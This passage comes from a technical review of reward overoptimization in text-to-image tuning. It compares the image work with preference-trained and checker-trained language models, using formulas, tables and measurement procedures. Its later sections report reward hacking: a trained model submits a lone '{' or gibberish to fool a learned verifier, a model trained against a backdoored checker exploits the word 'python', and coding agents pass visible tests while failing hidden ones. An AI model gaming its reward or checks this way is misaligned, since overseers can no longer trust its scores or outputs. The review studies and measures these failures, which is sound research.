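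3. A program discards pictures that score too low on either measure and keeps the most attractive remaining picture for each prompt.
4. The generator trains on the pictures that are left, and the cycle starts again.

After three rounds with Stable Diffusion XL, the share of questions with the right answer had risen under every evaluator.

| Test prompts | Who answered the questions | Before | After | Gain | Share of wrong answers removed |
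|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | BLIP-2, as in training | 83.5% | 85.2% | 1.7 | 10% |
| TIFA | PaLI, a different VQA model | 90.1% | 92.0% | 1.9 | 19% |
| DSG1K | PaLI | 83.4% | 86.3% | 2.9 | 17% |
| DSG1K | People | 70.9% | 74.3% | 3.4 | 12% |

The gain did not shrink when PaLI and people, rather than BLIP-2, judged the pictures. This is good evidence that the pictures improved and that the generator had not mainly exploited BLIP-2's mistakes. PaLI was much better at measuring the change than the absolute level. Its scores on the DSG1K prompts were about 12 points higher than people's, both before and after training.

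Sun and colleagues first asked raters which picture better matched the whole prompt, but they often disagreed. In the main study, raters instead answered about eight detailed questions per picture.

The optimization in this experiment was mild, because keeping one picture in eight for three rounds puts much less pressure on a scorer than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. Selecting with BLIP-2 alone for one round raised the aesthetic score from 60.9 to 61.9, so there was no sign yet of a trade-off. In the same study, Sun and colleagues also tuned the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues, which raised its TIFA score by 0.1 points but lowered its DSG1K score by 2.0.

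### Do evaluator families fail together?

The best recent evidence comes from the 202 pairs of clean and faulty pictures that Hong and colleagues used. In between 90 and 143 of these pairs, the detector and the ORM each gave both pictures the same score. If their ties were unrelated, we would expect about 105 such pairs, so the published totals don't show whether the two scorers tend to miss the same faults.

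The overlap is a problem even if it is due to chance. If two scorers each miss more than 70% of the faults, about half of the faults will go undetected by both, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

Evaluators from a different family than the training reward did detect some losses during training. When Hong and colleagues trained the smaller Janus-Pro on the detector or the ORM, HPS, DeQA and the aesthetic score fell. When they trained it on HPS, the scores for correct objects and for matching the prompt fell, and after about 1,200 steps the HPS score itself began to collapse. Preference models can therefore reveal side effects of training on detectors, and vice versa. Malformed objects are harder to detect this way because they only weakly affect the scores from several families.

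Large general-purpose models can also disagree about which generator is better. Ban and colleagues tuned Ideogram 4, another open image model, using rewards from their own preference model, a checklist of requested elements, and a check for correct lettering. Gemini preferred the tuned pictures in 40.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 57.9%. When PickScore was the preference model instead, Gemini preferred the tuned pictures in 52.4% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 45.1%. Developers can infer from such disagreement that at least one judge is unreliable for this comparison, but only people can determine which.

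### A model of shared errors

A simple model shows how much a shared error can inflate a held-out result. Let X be a picture's true quality, and suppose that the proxy P and the held-out score H each equal that quality plus an error:

$$P=X+E_P,\qquad H=X+E_H$$

Assume that X and both errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent of quality but have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with each other. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

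Suppose someone keeps pictures whose proxy score is two standard deviations above average, which is 2.83. For normal variables, the expected value of one given another is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one, multiplied by its value. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid P=p]=\frac{1}{2}\,p,\qquad \mathbb{E}[H\mid P=p]=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,p$$

When the proxy score p is 2.83, true quality is 1.41 above average and the held-out score is 2.12 above average. The proxy overstates the real gain by a factor of 2, and the held-out score overstates it by a factor of 1.5. In general, the held-out score overstates the gain by a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores' errors. This factor is 1 if the errors are independent and 2 if they are identical, in which case the held-out score adds no information.

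If the variances differ, the factor becomes

$$1+\frac{\rho\,\sigma_P\,\sigma_H}{\sigma_X^2}$$

where σ_P and σ_H are the standard deviations of the two errors and σ_X is that of true quality. The factor grows when pictures differ less in quality. If the variance of quality drops to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the factor rises from 1.5 to 3. This can happen late in training, when almost every picture is correct and most of the remaining variation in the score is error.

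Adding more evaluators of the same type doesn't reduce this bias, because averaging removes only the part of their errors that is unrelated to the proxy's. If five held-out scorers each have errors that correlate at 0.5 with the proxy's, their average still overstates the gain by a factor of 1.5.

Estimating ρ requires human labels. A researcher can put both scores on the labels' scale, subtract each picture's label from its two scores, and correlate the remainders. Correlating the raw scores would not measure ρ, because both scores follow true quality. The raw correlation is 0.75 in this example and would still be 0.5 if the errors were independent. Mistakes in the labels enter both remainders and inflate the estimate of ρ, so each picture should have several labels.

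The model describes selection from a fixed set of pictures and, like the earlier model with a single score, can't produce overoptimization. It fails if the proxy's error depends on quality, for example if a detector scores plain, empty pictures too highly. If c is the covariance between quality and the proxy's error, true quality changes in proportion to σ_X² + c, so it falls when c is below −σ_X². The model also fails if very large errors are common, the case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed.

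Reinforcement learning changes the generated images, so researchers need to estimate ρ again after tuning. No value of ρ accounts for the loss of a quality that neither score measures.

### When an evaluator becomes part of training

The mildest way for an evaluator to influence the result is through the choice of checkpoint. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, and a judge's win rate for each has an independent standard error of 1.25 points, roughly the uncertainty that Ban and colleagues report. The highest-scoring checkpoint will appear, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. The real effect is probably smaller, because the checkpoints are judged on the same prompts and so share some of the error.

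That is much less than the 8.8-point difference between the two judges of their final FLUX.2 model. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini to compare versions of their reward, so the whole recipe may suit its preferences. Arena votes offer a rough test of both judges. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The table assumes that the models on Arena were the versions trained on the team's own preference model.

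| Tuned model against its untuned version | Gemini (chose the checkpoint) | GPT-5.4 (held out) | Implied by Arena ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, without penalties for known faults | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58% |
| FLUX.2, final version | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 55.3% | 62.3% | 53% |

The held-out judge is closer to the human votes for FLUX.2 but much further away for Ideogram 4. The Arena prompts differ from the test prompts and the ratings have margins of error, but those margins are too small to explain a nine-point gap. Keeping a judge out of training removes one source of bias, but not the biases the judge already has.

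A check loses more of its independence when developers turn it into a reward. After their audit of failures, Ban and colleagues penalized both the garbled text described earlier and unwanted photorealism. When asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, for example, the tuned generator produced something closer to a photograph.

Photorealism is hard to judge from one picture, so the training program showed Qwen3.6-27B the tuned and untuned models' pictures for the same prompt side by side, in both orders, and asked which looked more photographic. It made this comparison only for prompts that called for a non-photographic style. A detected fault cancelled any positive preference reward. Applying the penalties without first checking whether they suited the prompt lowered Gemini's win rate from 63.5% to 55.9%.

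The penalties changed which prompts the model failed on more than how many it failed on. Of the 1,000 test prompts, the model without the penalties clearly lost to the untuned FLUX.2 on 204, and the model with them clearly lost on 234. Only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the two models to produce their final version.

Once the two fault detectors are part of the reward, they can no longer measure how well the penalties worked. The detector's score would improve if a generator stopped producing garbled text, but also if it learned to produce garbled text that Qwen misses. People or a different text reader would have to check which had happened. People would also have to examine a new sample of failures, since the detectors cover only the faults that the first audit found.

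Even the blind votes on Arena are not fully independent of the training, because the preference reward was trained on about 5 million earlier votes from the same site. If Arena's voters tend to overlook incorrect object counts, the reward and the human check share that error.

Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, compared their tuned generator with its starting point more directly. Their reward model scores match with the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. Over 10,000 training steps, all four scores rose on 400 prompts that they had kept out of training. Professional annotators then compared pictures from the tuned and original models for the same 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The result is

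$$\frac{G-B}{G+S+B}=41.3\%$$

where G, S and B count the prompts on which the tuned picture was better, about the same or worse. The figure would fit 71% better and 29% worse with no ties, or 50% better and 9% worse with 41% ties. With one verdict per prompt, the 95% margin of error is at most about 9 points, so the preference for the tuned model is clear.

This test supports the claim that people also preferred the tuned pictures, which the reward curves alone could not do. But it measures only overall preference for one finished model, so it doesn't show whether the pictures contain the right number of objects more often, whether they became less varied, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been even better. A study of Goodhart effects needs both information about specific faults, where Ban and colleagues learned more, and a clean comparison with the starting model, where Jin and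 colleagues did better.

### A measurement procedure

The following procedure would locate a divergence and show which of the three results it involves.

1. Before training, the researchers write down separate gold measures for requested content, image quality and variety. They also set aside two groups of prompts, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test.
2. They test each candidate evaluator on pairs of pictures that differ in a known way, such as one missing object or one malformed limb. The pairs should include pictures from a tuned generator.
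3. During training, they save checkpoints at fixed intervals, starting with the untuned model. At each one they record the proxy, an estimate of KL divergence, a score from a different evaluator family and a measure of variety across several pictures per prompt.
4. They choose a checkpoint with the first group of prompts and then stop changing the recipe.
5. People judge pictures from the untuned model, the chosen checkpoint, and at least one checkpoint on either side of it. The annotators see the pictures in random order, without model names, and answer separate questions about content and quality. To judge variety, they compare whole groups of pictures.
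6. The researchers compare the human results with every automatic score. They estimate the scorers' error rates separately for the untuned and tuned models, by the method described for GenEval's detector.

Keeping the final prompts unused until the fifth step matters most. If the researchers adjust the reward after seeing results on those prompts, they need new prompts for the next test.

The number of pictures depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Suppose one model draws 85% of its pictures correctly and another 90%. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each model needs about

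$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[0.85\times0.15+0.90\times0.10\right]}{(0.90-0.85)^2}\approx 680$$

independent pictures. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this. If the second model corrects the first on 10% of prompts and makes a new mistake on 5%, about 460 prompts are enough.

Labelling errors increase the number of pictures needed. If annotators mislabel 5% of both the correct and the incorrect pictures, the apparent accuracies become 81.5% and 86%. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 1,050 pictures per model, which is a good reason to collect several labels for each picture.

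The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but four pictures for the same prompt usually aren't, because some prompts are harder than others. If results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, using four pictures per prompt increases the required number by a factor of 1.9, to about 1,300 pictures from 325 prompts. Extra annotators don't replace extra prompts. Mao and colleagues collected 12,000 human judgements, but each of their ten comparisons used 100 prompts and twelve annotators. For a 70% win rate, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points if all 1,200 judgements in a comparison were independent, and 4.6 if the annotators always agreed.

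## Comparison with language models trained on human preferences

Research on language models has gone further than the image studies by fitting formulas to the rise and fall of a gold score. This research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far this training can go before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people.

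### A large reward model plays the human

Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels and serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They shifted all scores so that the original model averaged 0, and measured the gold score in standard deviations.

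The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the fitted gold curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The constants α and β take different values for each method and each proxy.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be correct at d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

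Both curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less smooth. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by one proxy's score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

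Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different causes. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for random error, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, which affects α. They attribute most of β to failures on unfamiliar answers. β fell smoothly as the proxy reward models got larger, so larger ones could withstand more optimization. The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

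### Where the curves peak

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the distance d* at which the gold score peaks and the height of the peak:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\quad R^*_{\text{bon}}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta};\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\quad R^*_{\text{RL}}=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

(A chart caption in the original paper gives α/2β as the maximum best-of-n score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

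Gao and colleagues plot the constants without listing them, so this example uses invented values. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 1 standard deviation above the original model when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats or about 147 samples. For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.48 when d = e² (about 7.4), which is a KL divergence of 55 nats. At 4 nats, it is only 0.92 and still rising. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain.

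At twice the distance where the gain peaks, the gain has fallen to zero under the best-of-n formula but is still 61% of its peak under the reinforcement learning formula. Both results hold whatever the constants.

The second formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels would raise the gold score. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k, assuming the constants stay the same and the distances add up. In the example, four rounds would raise it from 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

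### The same pattern in direct preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models of three sizes with seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

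Win rates again rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose constraints, most of the largest models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. The best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, so it is unclear from these data which of the two formulas has the right shape.

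Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the labelled pairs don't determine how much probability the model gives to other answers. Suppose the original model gives answers A, B and C equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons of A and B, one won by each, and none involving C. The training loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a model that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%.

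### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, another may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all score a second answer 1.2. The first answer ranks higher by mean score, 1.4 to 1.2. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.2 to 0.9, and by the mean minus half the variance, 1.2 to 1.08.

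*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. One version of the experiment flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The paper compared ways of combining scores from several reward models. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, it found no overoptimization when answers were ranked by their lowest score or by their mean score minus a variance penalty. Ranking by the mean alone still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy.

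Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). With a single reward model and noisy labels, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was clearly lower.

An ensemble can help only where its members disagree. Coste and colleagues varied the random seed but not the data or the underlying language model, so an error that all five models learned from the data would go undetected. Similarly, five copies of an object detector would all fail to detect a missing background.

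A reward model's accuracy on a test set only roughly predicts how well a model optimized against it will perform. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold measure for the others. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the optimized model's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy could lead to different results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs contained highly ranked answers. This is consistent with the earlier point that image scorers' errors do the most damage at the top of the ranking.

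### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they could not describe the relationship with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average gain over the original model satisfies

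$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit comes from the number of relevant answers that the labels cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about the rest. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so a large KL budget can't make up for a lack of labels. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the budget in proportion to log(pM). If pM rises from a thousand to a million, the second limit rises only from 7.6 to 14.5 nats, and the largest possible gain rises by 38%.

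This bound levels off but never falls. In the construction that nearly reaches it, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder does not lower the expected true reward. The theory explains where additional KL stops helping, but not why the gold score declines when the reward model is flawed.

In the language-model experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The peak gold score under best-of-n was close to linear in √log M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in log M fit that proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, but √log M fit the two larger proxies significantly better. The experiments only selected and reweighted existing answers, and did not train the language model further or use human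 labels. The curves were also fitted to the height of the peak, so they support the recommended KL budget only indirectly.

The result might carry over to image preference models such as PickScore, which learn from human comparisons. It has no direct counterpart for GenEval, because the detector's counting and position rules are not learned from preference labels.

### Synthetic gold and visible facts

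The gold reward model made it practical to score every stage of optimization, but the curves measure distance from that model's scores rather than from human judgements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can themselves differ from what people want. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may make correlated errors, since both are reward models of the same type.

With compositional images, people can check much of the goal directly. Coste and colleagues say that people comparing a language model's answers typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. When Bhatnagar had people judge whether pictures matched compositional prompts, one pair of labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures and another pair on 93 of 100. A human gold measure for content therefore needs fewer labels per picture than one for overall preference. However, the turning points reported earlier came from automatic scores.

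The image setting also allows separate gold measures for separate requirements. In RLHF, one number usually stands for accuracy, helpfulness, style and everything else, so a falling gold score does not show what got worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* points out that image rewards typically each cover one aspect of a picture. In Bhatnagar's human labels, the gain from tuning was much larger on prompts that asked for a position, a difference that an overall average would hide. On prompts that did not ask for a position, a person found a correct picture among three from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium about as often as a single picture from the tuned model was correct. On prompts that did, a person found a correct picture among eight from the untuned model for only 52% of the prompts, while a single picture from the tuned model was correct for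 92%.

Several gold measures need not share a single peak. Object counts can keep getting more accurate after the texture has begun to deteriorate. A quality that the reward ignores may also decline without rising first, as ImageReward scores seem to have done when Riise and colleagues selected pictures for predicted beauty.

Language models' answers also have some separable qualities, such as length. DPO tends to make answers longer, and Rafailov and colleagues tried a version that corrects for this. The correction changed how win rates depended on KL but did not remove overoptimization.

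### KL over text and over denoising steps

A KL divergence of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of change in a language model and an image generator. A language model writes one token at a time, and every token remains in the finished answer. The divergence between two models' answers is therefore exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A diffusion model discards its intermediate noisy pictures. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, an early method for tuning such models with rewards, proved the upper bound mentioned earlier, in which the sum runs over the denoising steps:

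$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\bigr)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The left side compares the final images of the tuned and original models and has no known closed form, so Fan and colleagues used the right side as their penalty.

The KL divergence summed over generation steps can differ a lot from the KL divergence between the finished pictures. For example, a "picture" could be a single number made in two steps, each adding a normal draw with variance 1. If tuning raises the mean of the first draw by 1 and lowers the mean of the second by 1, each step contributes 0.5 nats, so the sum is 1 nat. But the finished numbers have exactly the same distribution as before, so the divergence between them is 0.

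The sum also depends on how much noise the sampler adds. In the formula that Liu and colleagues use, a given change in the predicted velocity contributes an amount proportional to (a/2 + 1/a)², where a sets the noise level. They tried several levels, including 0.1 and 0.7, and the same change in velocity produces about 32 times as much KL at 0.1 as at 0.7. Without added noise, even a tiny change would make the sum infinite, although the pictures might look almost the same. Janus-Pro avoids both problems because it builds pictures from tokens, so its KL can be summed exactly as for text.

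Even among language models, KL values can be hard to compare. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on legal questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333 on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If the logged KL is an average per token, a value of 0.00725 would amount to about 3.6 nats over a 500-token answer.

The reported KL divergence also depends on how it is estimated. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues estimated KL as half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. If that logarithm covers a whole answer and follows a normal distribution, a true divergence of k nats gives an estimate of k + k²/2. The estimate is accurate for small divergences (0.105 for a true value of 0.1) but much too high for large ones (60 for a true value of 10).

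KL is still useful within one training run. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes image training in which human experts saw reward hacking begin at step 200. KL jumped at that step, while the mean and spread of the rewards did not clearly change. However, KL jumped at the same time for all the rewards, so the jump did not show which one was responsible.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score works better for comparing methods than plotting it against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted this way. This plot works less well for GenEval, where picture quality can keep falling after the score levels off.

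### The apparent conflict over KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score. Liu and colleagues found that it preserved image quality, but the two studies held different variables constant.

| | Gao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held equal | KL from the original model | Score on the training reward |
| Compared | Gold score | Automatic scores for image quality |
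| Effect of the penalty | No measurable gain | Much better quality after GenEval training |

Both results can hold in the same system. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, so a penalized run reaches a given proxy score at a lower KL. On the invented reinforcement learning curve above, for example, an unpenalized run might reach a certain proxy score at 225 nats, with a gold score of 0.88, while a penalized run reaches the same proxy score at 64 nats, with a gold score of 1.47. The penalty looks very helpful at equal proxy scores, but it makes no difference at equal KL because both runs lie on the same gold curve. It looks helpful at equal proxy scores only once the unpenalized run is well past the peak. Before the peak, the run with the lower KL has the lower gold score.

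The two teams also disagree about whether a penalty is equivalent to stopping early, partly because their proxies serve different purposes. Stopping the unpenalized run at 64 nats would give the same gold score of 1.47 with a lower proxy score. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the lower proxy score is no loss, since the proxy matters only as an estimate of the gold score. GenEval, however, measures whether the right objects are present, which image quality scores do not. A lower GenEval score at the same quality is therefore a real loss to the extent that the detector identifies the objects correctly.

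Liu and colleagues did not compare image quality at equal KL, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding about language models. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from the KL penalty. Flow-GRPO averaged 10.52 across seven quality and preference scores with the penalty and 7.75 without it, but this comparison was not made at equal KL either.

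The training methods may also differ in how much they restrain the model without a penalty. Gao and colleagues used PPO, which limits how far the model can move from its own recent version in each update. They note that this limit made KL grow much more slowly and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain. Flow-GRPO has a similar limit, but *GRPO-Guard* showed that it failed for above-average pictures. An explicit penalty may therefore have mattered more in the image experiments. Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

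### Fitting the curves to compositional image rewards

A limited search of preprints up to November 2026 found no study that fitted either of these curves to a compositional image reward. Among the closest, *GRPO-Guard* plots proxy and gold scores during training on GenEval but fits no formula to them. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) varies the strength of the KL constraint and tracks signs of reward hacking such as extreme brightness and saturation. But its prompts name only one kind of object, its reward is ImageReward, and it uses only three strengths, too few to test a formula with two constants.

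Bhatnagar measured best-of-n accuracy at every n from 1 to 32, with pickers that differ from the judges. This covers only 2.5 nats, whereas Gao and colleagues used data up to about 6 nats to choose their formula. A further study could reach 5.9 nats by generating 1,000 pictures for each of the 398 prompts. This would take about 154 GPU-hours at the rate of Bhatnagar's main study, which generated 258,048 pictures in about 100 GPU-hours. Having people judge the selected picture for every prompt at ten values of n would require 3,980 judgements, fewer than the 6,371 labels Bhatnagar collected.

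Such a study should pick images using graded scores, because the KL formula for best-of-n overstates the divergence when many images tie. Accuracy is also limited to values between zero and one, so the best-of-n formula could fit only part of the range.

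## Comparison with language models trained on checkable answers

A verifiable reward comes from a rule-based check, such as comparing an answer with a known solution, rather than from a model of human preferences. Developers use such rewards to train language models on mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues classify GenEval as verifiable, in contrast to PickScore. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong and colleagues describe rewards for pictures as "often non-verifiable imperfect proxies of human preferences", unlike rewards for text, where a program can check correctness. But one of the rewards they studied applies rules to a detector's output, much as GenEval does.

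### Exact rules applied to a fallible reading

The two descriptions fit different parts of the same reward, which can be written as

$$R(x,c)=g\bigl(f(x),\,c\bigr)$$

Here x is the picture and c the prompt. The detector f turns the picture into a list of labelled boxes, and the rule g compares that list with the prompt. The rule is exact, so if the prompt specifies four giraffes and the list has four giraffe boxes, the picture always gets full marks for counting. But the detector can misread the picture, so the reward verifies only the list of boxes.

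Hong and colleagues' description also needs a qualification, because the number of giraffes is a fact that a person can verify by counting, not a matter of preference, even though the program can't verify it reliably. Checks on text have weaknesses too, as the table shows.

| Check | Checked exactly | Left unchecked | False pass | False fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Number and position of the detected boxes | Whether the boxes match the picture; realism | Five giraffes, two of them merged into one box, for "four giraffes" | A toothbrush that the detector labels a bird |
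| Mathematical answer | Whether the extracted answer equals the reference under fixed rules | The reasoning; whether the reference is right | 10,001 accepted where the answer is 10,000 | "3 hours" where the reference is "180 minutes" |
| Unit tests | The program's results on the tested inputs | All other inputs; readability | A program that has memorized the test inputs | A working program that lacks a detail the task never mentioned |
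| Formal proof | Whether the proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement matches the original problem | A proof from contradictory assumptions | A true theorem mistranslated into a false one |

These checks also differ in when the step that can go wrong happens. Someone translates a mathematical problem into a formal statement once, before the prover starts, so a bad translation affects only that problem. GenEval's detector processes every new picture, so its errors can affect every prompt. Answer checkers for mathematics are in between, since the reference answer is fixed but the program must find and interpret the answer in each new response. GenEval is therefore less verifiable than any of the three text checks, though its rules are easier to inspect than a preference model's score.

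### Errors in checking mathematical answers

Like GenEval's detector, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct work. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model answers to questions from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference, and in a separate check its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. The researchers then tested three common checkers on one strong model's answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder sets.

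One checker also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models. This is clearer evidence of declining checker accuracy than the growing gap between GenEval and human scores, because that gap can widen even when GenEval's error rates stay the same.

*TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That is a share of all rejections, so it isn't comparable with the 14% of correct answers that Huang and colleagues' checkers rejected. Error rates also depend on how checkers are configured. In another audit in the review, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

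The effect on training depends on whether the model can exploit the errors. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant ρ⁺, so random errors shrink the training signal by the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. (The correction for GenEval's error rates divides by the same quantity.) Flipping the reward on 40% of questions leaves a factor of only 0.2. In one study that did this, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Other models tolerated less noise.

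Checker errors do far more harm when a model can trigger them at will. When researchers altered an arithmetic checker to credit wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect without planting an error. They fine-tuned a small language model as a verifier to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning raised its precision on a fixed test from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used the verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o independently scored answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. Qwen had learned to submit a single character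 such as "{", or long strings of gibberish. This is overoptimization, with GPT-4o as the gold measure. Without fine-tuning, the verifier did worse on the fixed test, but Qwen did not exploit it during training.

Models also learn to avoid outputs that a checker wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Similarly, the Flow-GRPO model trained without a KL penalty stopped drawing toys for "a purple bear".

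### Programs that pass their tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing the visible tests can overstate a program's quality. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and run them repeatedly. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked in combination, as the task description required. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden tests used both in one query.

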